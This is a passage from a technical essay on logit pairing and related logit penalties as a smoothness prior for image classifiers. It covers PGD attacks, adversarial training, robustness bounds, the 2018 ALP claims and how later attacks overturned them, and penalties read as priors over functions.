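# Logit-based regularisation as a smoothness prior for classifiers off the training distribution

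## Logits, adversarial examples and inputs outside the training distribution

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which contain millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes these parameters on labelled examples until the network classifies most of the examples correctly, but this does not guarantee how it will behave on other inputs. Around 2013, researchers showed that an accurate image classifier can change its answer when a picture is altered too slightly for a person to notice.

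Logit-based regularisation is one response to this problem. Regularisation adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, so that training favours some functions over others that fit the labelled examples equally well. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed a term that grows as the classifier's raw class scores for two related inputs differ more. They suggested that this term acts as a prior, a preference for certain functions that doesn't depend on the labels, and that it helps the classifier behave sensibly away from its training data. Their suggestion draws on several ideas from robustness research.

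### Logits, softmax, cross-entropy and margin

For an input x, a classifier with K classes computes a vector z = f(x) of K raw scores, the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a picture shows a cat and the classes are cat, dog and truck. The table gives one set of logits and then the same logits multiplied by ten.

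| Class | Logit | Probability | Logit × 10 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 2 | 0.705 | 20 | 0.99995 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.259 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| Truck | −1 | 0.035 | −10 | about 0 |

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Here it is −log 0.705, or about 0.35. If the picture had shown a dog, the loss would have been 1.35. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit of any other class, so in the first case it is 2 − 1 = 1. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

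Adding 5 to all three logits changes neither the probabilities nor the margin. Multiplying them by ten keeps the predicted class the same but raises the margin to 10 and lowers the loss to about 0.00005. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to the input) can then shrink until a computer rounds it to zero. This is one cause of gradient masking, where a model looks robust only because gradient-based attacks miss errors that exist. Some attacks therefore maximise the negative of the margin instead of the cross-entropy. The negative margin is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, though it also depends on the scale of the logits.

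### Adversarial examples and threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input x' that lies within a small distance ε of a natural input x and that the classifier gets wrong. Many authors also require that the classifier gets x right, so that the error can be attributed to the perturbation. The definition assumes that a change of at most ε never alters the true class, which is false when ε is large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half of its full range can turn any picture uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the pictures apart.

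The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, and its shape depends on the distance measure. Under the L-infinity norm, every pixel value may change at once, each by at most ε. The L2 norm measures straight-line distance, so it limits the total change but lets an attacker concentrate that change on a few pixels. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. RobustBench uses an L-infinity radius of 8/255 or an L2 radius of 0.5 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity radius of 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

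Neither CIFAR-10 ball contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and shifting each by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, far outside the L2 ball. Shifting a single number by 0.5 stays within the L2 ball but is about 16 times the L-infinity limit. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and radius.

The ball is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and may do. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. Definitions of a black-box attacker vary. Kannan and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the parameters and cannot query the model. Such an attacker has to build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019),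 a black-box attacker can observe the model's outputs. Two black-box accuracies may therefore refer to attackers with quite different levels of access. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but Carlini and colleagues stress that the converse does not hold.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class. The targeted task is harder, so a model's accuracy tends to look better under targeted attack. Kannan and colleagues report only targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are very similar, and they don't consider confusing two similar breeds of dog a meaningful failure. That reason is fair, but their ImageNet figures don't measure how well the model resists untargeted attacks.

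### How projected gradient descent searches the ball

Projected gradient descent (PGD) has long been the standard white-box attack. With an L-infinity ball it runs as follows.

1. Start at x, or at a random point inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step size α, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here.
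4. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from its original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of steps. Then, if the budget allows, restart from another random point.

Each step replaces the current x' with Π(x' + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. The attack succeeds on this image if the model misclassifies any point along any run. For an L2 ball, the step follows the gradient's direction instead of its signs.

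Changing the number of steps and starting points in an attack can change the measured accuracy of the same model by about four percentage points. Mądry and colleagues attacked a robust classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.01. Forty steps cover a distance of 0.4, which is enough to reach the edge of the ball from its centre but not to cross from one side to the other. The classifier's accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps from a single start, 91.8% under 100 steps from a single start, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starts. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered another network's accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

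Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, cite a long-standing recommendation to run projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks for at least 1,000 steps, although an undefended ImageNet model fell after a median of three. They also found that PGD often loops on images it cannot break. It steps outside the ball of allowed perturbations, the projection puts it back, and it returns to a point it has already visited. With a fixed step size, it then repeats the same path, so further steps don't help, but restarting from a different point may still lead somewhere new.

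Croce and Hein are more critical of PGD, blaming its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss for many inflated robustness claims. They built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. On more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Doldo and colleagues, by contrast, report that plain PGD on ImageNet typically lands within 1% of RobustBench's ensemble of attacks. The results probably differ because Doldo and colleagues took their models from a leaderboard of adversarially trained networks, while Croce and Hein's sample included several defences that turned out to be broken. So PGD seems adequate for familiar kinds of model and least trustworthy for new defences, where people most want to rely on it.

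### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small. Mądry and colleagues write it as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over inputs x with labels y, and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximisation holds the model fixed and searches the ball around one training input for the point with the highest loss. This is the attacker's problem, and PGD supplies an approximate answer. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss at the point that the search found, still with the original label. Since the model has now changed, the search starts again for the next batch. The cost is considerable: with k attack steps, training takes very roughly k times as long.

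The robustness gained from adversarial training depends on the quality of the inner search. When Mądry and colleagues trained large-ε models against a one-step attack, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produced and showed no robustness to PGD. The evidence for PGD itself was better. When they restarted it 100,000 times on individual images, they found many separate peaks of the loss, all of similar height. This suggests that one run does about as well as many, at least for attacks that use gradients, but the result covers only particular networks and doesn't rule out a higher peak that no run reached. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that a search that misses the true maximum returns too low a value, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The optimiser may then drift towards models on which the search fails, because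 their measured loss is low.

### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly at every point of the ball. Nobody can check every point, and an exact calculation is usually infeasible for large networks. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, since a better attack might succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

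A certificate is a proof that no point in the ball changes the predicted class. One way to prove this is to bound how fast the margin can fall. If the margin at x is 1 and can drop by at most 4 per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than 0.25 can change the predicted class. The real distance to the nearest error may be much larger, which is why *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes certificates as conservative lower bounds on that distance. The fraction of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

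If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack breaks 400 of those, and a verifier certifies 300 others, then true robust accuracy lies between 30% and 50%, and the status of 200 images is unknown. The attack gives the upper bound and the verifier the lower bound, though papers that report error or loss instead of accuracy swap these terms. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) closed the gap for some networks by finding either a proof or an adversarial example for every test image. This is hard to do for larger networks, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still runs its experiments on a seven-layer network. A certificate also covers only the images it was computed for, as Carlini and colleagues point out, while the inputs that matter in use are new ones.

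Kannan and colleagues had no certificates for their models and acknowledged as much. Every robustness figure in their paper is an upper bound.

### Three meanings of "off the training distribution"

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, and an input can fall outside it in several largely unrelated ways.

An input outside the training set may still lie inside the ball around a training input. Adversarial training and related methods act on this region directly, because their inner search for adversarial examples covers it. The region is larger than the training set, but the 8/255 balls around all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images together fill less than one part in 10^3,600 of the space of possible images.

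An input may also be changed in a way that training never used, as when a model trained on L-infinity perturbations is given a rotated picture, a blurred one, or an L2 perturbation. Carlini and colleagues advise testing any proposed general defence on rotations, translations, common corruptions and random noise. Perturbations of the same kind as in training, but larger, also fall outside the training distribution. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at ε = 0.3, held up well to that radius and lost accuracy sharply just beyond it. It also kept quite good accuracy under L2 attacks, which it was not trained on, though that measurement used PGD and so is again only an upper bound.

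Finally, an input may be far from all data, like a screen of random static. Softmax probabilities sum to one whatever the input, so the classifier has to divide probability among classes such as cat, dog and truck even when the picture shows none of them. Mądry and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on networks that give highly confident predictions for unrecognisable images. Such inputs often have no correct class, and robust accuracy is then undefined.

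### The manifold picture

Kannan and colleagues explain why their method might work by referring to functions with "undefined behavior off the training manifold". A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly of many dimensions, inside a larger space. The idea is that natural images occupy a very thin part of the space of all pixel arrangements. Turning a cat's head or dimming the light moves an image along the surface, and the result is still a natural photograph. Most other directions lead off the surface. If the surface around a CIFAR-10 image had 30 dimensions (an illustrative number), a random perturbation would have on average about 1% of its squared length along the surface and 99% pointing away from it.

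A small example shows why this could matter. Suppose every input has two coordinates and the second is zero for all training data, so the data lie on a line. Let the margin be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Since x₂ is always zero in training, the training loss does not depend on w₂, and w₂ keeps its initial value, say 50. Shifting x₂ by only −0.03 then lowers a margin of 1 to −0.5, and the classifier gets that input wrong, although its fit to the training data has not changed.

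Real networks are not linear, and nobody knows the exact shape of the surface on which natural images lie. Wiyatno and colleagues list the push off this manifold as one explanation of adversarial examples among several, including the near-linearity of deep networks, and Kannan and colleagues offer their own account as a hypothesis. In the two-coordinate example, at least, adding copies of the training inputs with x₂ = ±0.03 and the same labels remedies the problem by making the loss depend on w₂.

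## The argument made for logit pairing in 2018

Kannan and colleagues wanted to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, where earlier attempts had failed against multi-step attacks. They departed from the min-max method by putting both clean images and perturbed copies in every minibatch, the small group of images used for each parameter update, and applying cross-entropy to both. They called this mixed-minibatch PGD, or M-PGD, and reported that it worked better for them than training on perturbed copies alone. Logit pairing added an extra term to the M-PGD loss.

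### Three penalties on the logits

The general form of the extra term is λ · L(f(x), f(x')), where L measures how far apart two logit vectors are and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) applies it to a clean image xᵢ and its own perturbed copy x'ᵢ. With a squared distance and m clean images in the minibatch, training minimises

J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x'ᵢ)‖²

where J is the M-PGD loss. Suppose a picture of a cat has logits (5, 2, −1) for cat, dog and truck, and its perturbed copy has (5, −1, 2). Cross-entropy is the same for both, about 0.05, because the probability of "cat" is the same. But the perturbation has swapped dog and truck, and the pairing penalty registers this as 3² + 3² = 18.

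Later papers differ in what they mean by ALP. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) write the objective with cross-entropy on clean images only, so only the pairing term trains the model to classify the perturbed copy correctly. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point out that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended the version with M-PGD. They also trace a similar penalty to a 2017 paper by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, who used it to address domain shift, not adversarial perturbations.

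Clean logit pairing (CLP) needs no attack during training. It splits a minibatch of randomly chosen clean images into halves and pairs them off:

J_clean + λ · (2/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ₊ₘ⁄₂)‖², for i from 1 to m/2

Here J_clean is the ordinary training loss. The two images in a pair usually belong to different classes.

Logit squeezing drops the pairs and penalises the size of the logits directly. Kannan and colleagues describe it in words, and Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, write the loss as J_clean + β · ‖Z‖, where Z holds all the logits of the minibatch, ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and β sets the strength of the penalty. CLP and squeezing add almost no computation to ordinary training, whereas ALP requires all the computation needed to generate adversarial examples.

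### The argument in five steps

Kannan and colleagues devote a single paragraph to why ALP might work. They introduce the following explanation with the words "We hypothesize".

1. Cross-entropy alone leaves a classifier's behaviour off the training manifold undetermined, so training is prone to pick spurious functions that fit the training data.
2. Adversarial training adds the assumption that a small perturbation in any direction keeps the class. This forces the classifier to behave sensibly over a much larger region.
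3. Adversarial training does not tell the model which clean image a perturbed copy came from.
4. Pairing supplies this link. The logits then come to depend on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears, and ignore the spurious directions that adversarial perturbations exploit.
5. One can also think of the process as distillation from the clean domain to the adversarial domain and back.

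The argument's starting point is partly a mathematical fact, which the two-coordinate example illustrated and which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) also point out in *mixup*. Whether training settles on a badly behaved function is an empirical question, because the architecture and optimiser also influence which function is learned. There is strong evidence that it does so close to the training images, since an ordinarily trained ImageNet model kept only 0.7% accuracy under the white-box attacks that Kannan and colleagues ran. That figure does not measure behaviour on inputs far from all data, which the phrase "off the training manifold" also covers.

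The definition of an adversarial example already assumes that small perturbations keep the class. The claim that adversarial training "forces" sensible behaviour is empirical, and the paper's own ImageNet experiment hardly supports it, since M-PGD without pairing reached only 3.9%. The implementation was probably at fault, because *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reached 49.7% with adversarial training and no pairing under a ten-step attack of the same size, though on a different network. Even so, "in any direction" overstates what the training enforces. The ImageNet training attacks were targeted, and Engstrom and colleagues note that a targeted attack no longer searches for the highest loss.

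The loss function compares the perturbed copy with a label and never with the clean image, so it has no direct link between the two images. That the model needs such a link is still a guess, because cross-entropy already pushes both images towards the same label, and the swap of dog and truck in the example above does not reduce accuracy.

The argument depends mostly on the step from matched logits to meaningful features. Pairing rewards a classifier for ignoring the perturbations that the training attack finds. But the attack would have to find every spurious direction and no meaningful one to leave only meaningful features, and nothing guarantees that. A classifier that recognises cats by the sofa they sit on can match its logits perfectly, because a perturbation of 16/255 does not remove the sofa. The penalty is also low when the training attack fails to find a harmful perturbation.

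Some evidence suggests that ALP's effect extends beyond the perturbations used in training. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) reports that ALP made predictions markedly steadier under noise, blur and simulated weather. For one model fine-tuned with ALP, two measures of how much the predictions change fell by 41% and 40%. These results support the claim about a larger region better than accuracy under attack does, but steadier predictions could still depend on the sofa.

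The comparison with distillation is an interpretation, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. In ordinary distillation an already trained teacher supplies the targets, whereas in ALP one network produces both sets of logits. Because the penalty is symmetric, it may also move the clean logits towards the perturbed ones. Xie and colleagues prefer a one-way reading, in which the clean logits serve as a noise-free reference for "denoising" the perturbed ones.

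*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) challenges the idea of matching clean and adversarial logits at all. It reports that ALP raised robustness but visibly lowered clean accuracy, and suggests that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, which would make it unreasonable to force their logits together. Consistent with this, Xie and Yuille (2019) found in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* that the two kinds of image produce clearly different averages and variances inside a network. But a cat image and its slightly perturbed copy still have the same correct label, so the difference in distributions seems to explain why matching is hard to learn more than why it would be wrong.

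Kannan and colleagues did not test any of these steps separately. They measured accuracy under attack, which can rise for other reasons. They did not measure which features the logits depended on, or whether perturbations off the manifold affected the logits less than changes along it.

### The results reported in 2018

The table gives their white-box and black-box accuracies. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

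| Dataset | Largest ε | Attack steps | White-box, M-PGD | White-box, ALP | Black-box, M-PGD | Black-box, ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 93.2% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 10 | 44.4% | 46.9% | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | 16/255 | up to 10 | 3.9% | 27.9% | 36.5% | 46.7% |

The white-box accuracy reported for ImageNet did not hold under stronger attacks. Within months, Engstrom and colleagues ran a longer targeted PGD attack on the ImageNet model that the ALP team had released, which reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. The team acknowledged the result but replied that the published numbers came from different, unreleased models. This reply does little to support the original claim, because Xie and Yuille later trained a network with the published settings and measured 38.1% accuracy under ten attack steps and 2.1% under 2,000.

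The original attacks were short: ten steps of at most 2/255 each cover 20/255, too little to cross a ball 32/255 wide.

The abstract presents the ImageNet gain as a rise from 1.5% to 27.9%. The 1.5% comes from an earlier defence by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, so the fairer baseline for pairing is the 3.9% from M-PGD. ALP also lowered accuracy on clean images, with Kannan and colleagues reporting "a slight dip" to 72% on ImageNet.

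On the smaller datasets the claimed gains were already modest, at 3.2 points on MNIST and 2.5 on SVHN. The penalty strength, λ, needed little tuning. Any value between roughly 0.2 and 1 helped on MNIST, though on SVHN the benefit disappeared above about 2. Mosbach and colleagues still found a gain on MNIST under a much stronger attack, but only 1.7 points over the same mixed training without pairing.

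### Why would pairing unrelated images help?

Kannan and colleagues first ran CLP as an ablation, to separate the effect of the pairing loss from the effect of choosing matched pairs. It was the closest they came to testing their argument, because random pairs should not help if the benefit comes from the link between a perturbed copy and its original.

CLP and logit squeezing did seem to help, even though none of these models were trained on adversarial examples. On SVHN, CLP reached 39.1% accuracy under white-box attack, against 44.4% for M-PGD, and 55.8% under black-box attack, against 55.4%. On MNIST, logit squeezing did slightly better than CLP and reached 86.4% under white-box attack, against 93.2% for M-PGD.

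This does not follow from the argument for ALP. A cat and a truck have few meaningful features in common, so a good classifier should give them different logits. If it gives the cat (5, 2, −1) and the truck (−1, 2, 5), both predictions are right, but the CLP penalty is 36 + 36 = 72. Halving every logit cuts the penalty to 18 without changing either prediction, so one easy way to reduce the CLP penalty is to shrink the logits.

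Kannan and colleagues suspected that CLP was teaching the model to produce smaller logits and so penalising overconfidence, which is why they tried logit squeezing. This is a problem for their account of ALP, because halving the logits also cuts the ALP penalty to a quarter. Some of ALP's effect might therefore come from smaller logits rather than from meaningful features.

The best CLP results also relied on adding random Gaussian noise to the training images. On MNIST, such noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from almost nothing to about 25%. Shafahi and colleagues suggest, much as in the manifold argument, that a penalty on clean images shapes the function only on the manifold, and that noisy images extend its effect to the surrounding space. In one of their MNIST experiments, squeezing with β = 2 and added noise gave 76% accuracy under a 40-step attack. Without the noise, accuracy was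 0% under the attack and only 64% on clean test images.

However, weak attacks may explain much of the puzzle. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own MNIST models and attacked them from 10,000 random starts, which reduced accuracy to 4.1% for CLP and 5.0% for logit squeezing.

### Label smoothing and mixup

Kannan and colleagues compared logit pairing with two existing regularisers that also discourage extreme outputs or constrain the function at inputs away from the training images. Label smoothing lowers the correct class's target probability from 1 to 1 − δ and divides δ equally among the other classes. With three classes and δ = 0.1, the targets are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log 18, about 2.89, and any larger margin raises the loss.

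Label smoothing fixes only the differences between logits. It gives the same loss for (2.89, 0, 0) and (102.89, 100, 100), whereas logit squeezing penalises the second set far more heavily. Kannan and colleagues give this as the reason why the methods are only somewhat related. The distinction may matter less in practice, because cross-entropy does not change when all logits shift by the same amount, so gradient descent has no tendency to create a large shift. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) also derives a squeezing effect from label smoothing itself.

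In recent theory the two are even more similar, at least for linear classifiers. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) treats label smoothing as one of a family of convex penalties on the logits. Training on separable data pushes the logits towards infinity unless a penalty makes them cluster around a finite target. Accuracy on new data then depends little on which penalty is used or how strong it is. The main analysis has two classes and a single logit, so there is no common shift of the logits to leave free. It also covers only ordinary accuracy, and the penalties could still differ in robustness to an attacker.

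Mixup creates new training inputs by blending two images and their labels in the same proportion t:

x̃ = t · xᵢ + (1 − t) · xⱼ and ỹ = t · yᵢ + (1 − t) · yⱼ

Mixup gives an equal blend of a cat image and a truck image the target "half cat, half truck". Its prior is that the classifier's output should change linearly between training examples, which Zhang and colleagues expect to reduce undesirable oscillations outside those examples. Mixup addresses the same gap in the training loss as ALP, but at different points, because it constrains the function along the lines that join training images, and an equal blend of two photographs usually lies far outside the 16/255 ball around either.

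Kannan and colleagues reported that a 101-layer ImageNet network attacked with PGD had an accuracy of 0.1% with mixup, 1.6% with label smoothing and 30.2% with ALP. They gave no figure for adversarial training without pairing on that network, so the comparison doesn't show how much pairing itself contributed. The 2.1% that Xie and Yuille measured under 2,000 steps also came from a 101-layer network trained with the ALP settings, which suggests that most of ALP's lead depended on the attack being short.

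## What each penalty assumes about the function

Kannan and colleagues describe logit pairing as a prior that moves the model towards "a more accurate understanding of the classes". A penalty term does correspond fairly exactly to a prior over functions, but this prior favours functions whose logits agree on the chosen pairs and contains no information about what a cat or a truck looks like.

### From a penalty to a prior

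Suppose training minimises the average loss over n labelled examples plus λΩ(f), where Ω(f) is a number that is larger for less desirable functions. Let the loss be cross-entropy, and write p(yᵢ | xᵢ, f) for the probability that f gives to the correct label. Multiplying the objective by −n then turns the problem into maximising

Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, f) − nλΩ(f)

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a function given the labels is proportional to the probability of the labels given the function, times the function's prior probability. The sum is the logarithm of the first factor. If the prior is proportional to exp(−nλΩ(f)), the remaining term is its logarithm, up to a constant. Training then maximises the probability of the function given the labels, and the resulting function is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.5, a function whose Ω is larger by 0.01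 is exp(5), or about 148, times less probable under the prior.

Weight decay, the most familiar case, penalises the sum of the squared parameters. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* that this corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the parameters. Penalties on the function itself are also old. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, writes the objective in the same form and notes that people usually choose the penalty Ω from prior knowledge. For instance, if the true function should be smooth, they can make Ω large for functions with high curvature.

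In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) defend smoothness as a prior belief by observing that the outputs of most natural systems vary smoothly in space and time. This applies only partly to image classes, because the class has to change somewhere and we can't tell from the observation how far from a photograph the smooth region should extend.

### Where the reading is loose

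The strength of an ordinary prior does not depend on the number of labels n, so enough data eventually outweigh it. If λ stays fixed, the prior exp(−nλΩ(f)) becomes sharper as n grows, so the penalty never loses its influence.

Ω also depends on the training inputs, and it constrains the function only in the balls around them. Two functions that agree in those balls have the same Ω, even if one gives absurd outputs on random static. This is only a minor objection to calling Ω a prior, because a classifier only models labels given inputs.

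The attack is harder to reconcile with a prior. An untargeted attack on cross-entropy uses the correct label, whereas a prior should not depend on the labels. The perturbed copy also depends on the current model, but training normally treats it as fixed while updating the parameters. This would give the right gradient if the attack exactly maximised the pairing penalty. ALP's attack maximises cross-entropy instead, so the update omits the parameters' effect on which copy the attack finds and may not lower any fixed Ω(f).

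A constant function makes every pairing penalty zero, which gives it the highest prior probability. Only the cross-entropy term keeps training away from it, so anything the network learns about the classes has to come from the labels. *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* (Helland and VanHoudnos, 2021) reports a collapse to a constant prediction with TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the output probabilities for a clean image and a perturbed copy. When the weight of the penalty was set to 10,000, the CIFAR-10 network classified every image as a ship. Weight decay also favours a constant function, since a network with all its parameters at zero is constant.

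The phrase "most probable function" is also ambiguous, because the most probable parameters need not produce the most probable function. Suppose a single parameter θ has a standard normal prior and the logit is exp(θ). The most probable θ is 0, which gives a logit of 1. But the most probable logit is exp(−1), about 0.37, because the exponential compresses all negative values of θ into the range between 0 and 1, which raises the density there. Rudner and colleagues describe a correction, derived by Wolpert in 1993, that subtracts ½ log det G(θ) from the log prior. The matrix G measures how strongly the function's outputs respond to the parameters, and the correction requires too much computation for a large network.

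A penalty on the outputs avoids part of this problem because the function that minimises the loss plus the penalty does not depend on how it is parameterised. Miyato and colleagues count this as an important advantage over weight decay. But calling that function the most probable one still assumes a particular probability distribution over functions.

### Priors stated directly over functions

Rudner and colleagues derive the penalty from a prior. They choose a set of "context points", inputs at which they want to influence the function, and put a zero-mean Gaussian on the logits there. If v lists the logits of one class at all the context points, the penalty is proportional to vᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the prior's covariance matrix. They compute C from the features of a fixed network, either pretrained or random, so that under the prior the logits at two points with similar features tend to vary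 together. They also add weight decay.

The connection with pairing is easiest to see with two context points that have identical features. If the feature vector has length 1, C has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The penalty is then 2/3 for the logits (1, 1) and 2 for (1, −1). As the feature vector gets longer, the penalty for (1, 1) falls towards zero, while the penalty for (1, −1) stays at 2. In the limit, the penalty for any two logits (a, b) is (a − b)²/2, which is a pairing penalty. Squared logit pairing on fixed pairs therefore corresponds to a Gaussian prior over functions that favours agreement between paired logits, with equal weight on every value they could share.

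The prior that Rudner and colleagues use pulls the logits at the context points towards zero, and so towards equal probabilities for all classes, which is a sensible default for inputs that belong to none of them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they took the context points from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, and tested whether the classifier was less certain about photographs of house numbers than about CIFAR-10 images. In a random pair of one house number and one CIFAR-10 image, the house number had the less certain prediction 99.4% of the time, against 93.0% for a network with ordinary parameter regularisation. The two networks were about equally accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

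They report no adversarial attacks, so this is evidence about inputs far from the training data, not about the perturbation ball. ALP does not constrain distant inputs in this way.

### What each pair measures

The Jacobian of the logits, J, is a matrix with one row per class and one column per pixel value, whose entry ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which logit k changes with pixel value i. (From here on, J denotes this matrix and not the M-PGD loss.) For a small perturbation δ, f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ, so the squared pairing penalty is about ‖Jδ‖². What the penalty measures therefore depends on the choice of δ.

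| Partner of the clean input x | Penalty, for small perturbations | Constrained directions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with Gaussian noise of variance σ² | σ²‖J‖²_F, on average | All, equally |
| Copy with the most different logits in an L2 ball | ε²s₁² | The most sensitive one |
| Copy that maximises cross-entropy (ALP) | ε²‖Jv‖² for an L2 attack along the unit vector v | The attack's own |
| Another random clean input (CLP) | Twice the total variance of the logits, on average | None in particular |

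For Gaussian noise, the cross terms in ‖Jδ‖² average to zero, leaving σ²‖J‖²_F, where the squared Frobenius norm ‖J‖²_F is the sum of all squared entries of J. Bishop arrived at nearly the same penalty without any pairs. He took a network trained on noisy inputs with their original targets and expanded its squared-error loss for small noise. This produced a squared-slope term and a second term, containing second derivatives, that could be negative without limit. If there is plenty of data and the network is flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss, it predicts the average target for each input there, and the second term vanishes. This leaves ½σ²‖J‖²_F, where J is now the Jacobian of the network's outputs.

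For cross-entropy with two classes, one logit a and output probability y, Bishop's result amounts to a penalty of ½σ² · y(1 − y) · ‖∇a‖². The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when y = 0.5 but only about 0.001 when y = 0.999. Training on noisy copies therefore barely penalises the slope of the logit where the network is confident, whereas a pairing penalty on the logits applies with the same weight everywhere. The Gaussian noise that Kannan and colleagues added for CLP was itself a smoothness penalty, which may be why noise alone raised accuracy on MNIST.

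To first order, the worst perturbation of length ε changes the logits by a squared distance of ε²s₁², where s₁ is the spectral norm of J, the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proves that adversarial training with a loss on the distance between clean and perturbed logits is equivalent to penalising an operator norm of this kind. The proof applies to networks built from piecewise linear units and requires the whole ball of allowed perturbations to lie inside a region where the network is exactly linear. For an L-infinity ball and squared distance between logits, the corresponding norm is NP-hard to compute, so a gradient search can only approximate it.

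Noise constrains the most sensitive direction much less than a worst-case perturbation of the same length does. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise of typical length ε has variance σ² = ε²/3,072 per value. With ten classes, ‖J‖²_F lies between s₁² and 10s₁², which makes the noise penalty between about 300 and 3,000 times smaller than the worst-case penalty. A larger λ can make up for that, but the noise penalty would still act on all directions in which the logits change.

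Roth and colleagues also tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10. A network with a direct penalty on s₁ was about as robust to a ten-step attack as an adversarially trained one. Both methods enlarged the linear regions around test images but had no effect around inputs drawn uniformly at random from the input space. This is evidence against extending the claim about sensible behaviour "off the training manifold" to inputs far from all data.

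Helland and VanHoudnos had less success with penalties computed only from slopes at the clean image. Under PGD, their networks were more robust than undefended ones but less robust than adversarially trained ones. The results may differ because Roth and colleagues preferred a version of their penalty that compares the logits at x and x + εv, where v is the most sensitive direction. This comparison also captures curvature, which the slope at x misses.

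ALP chooses its perturbed copy of the input to increase cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient with respect to the input is therefore g = Jᵀ(p − y), and a small L2 attack moves the input along v = g/‖g‖.

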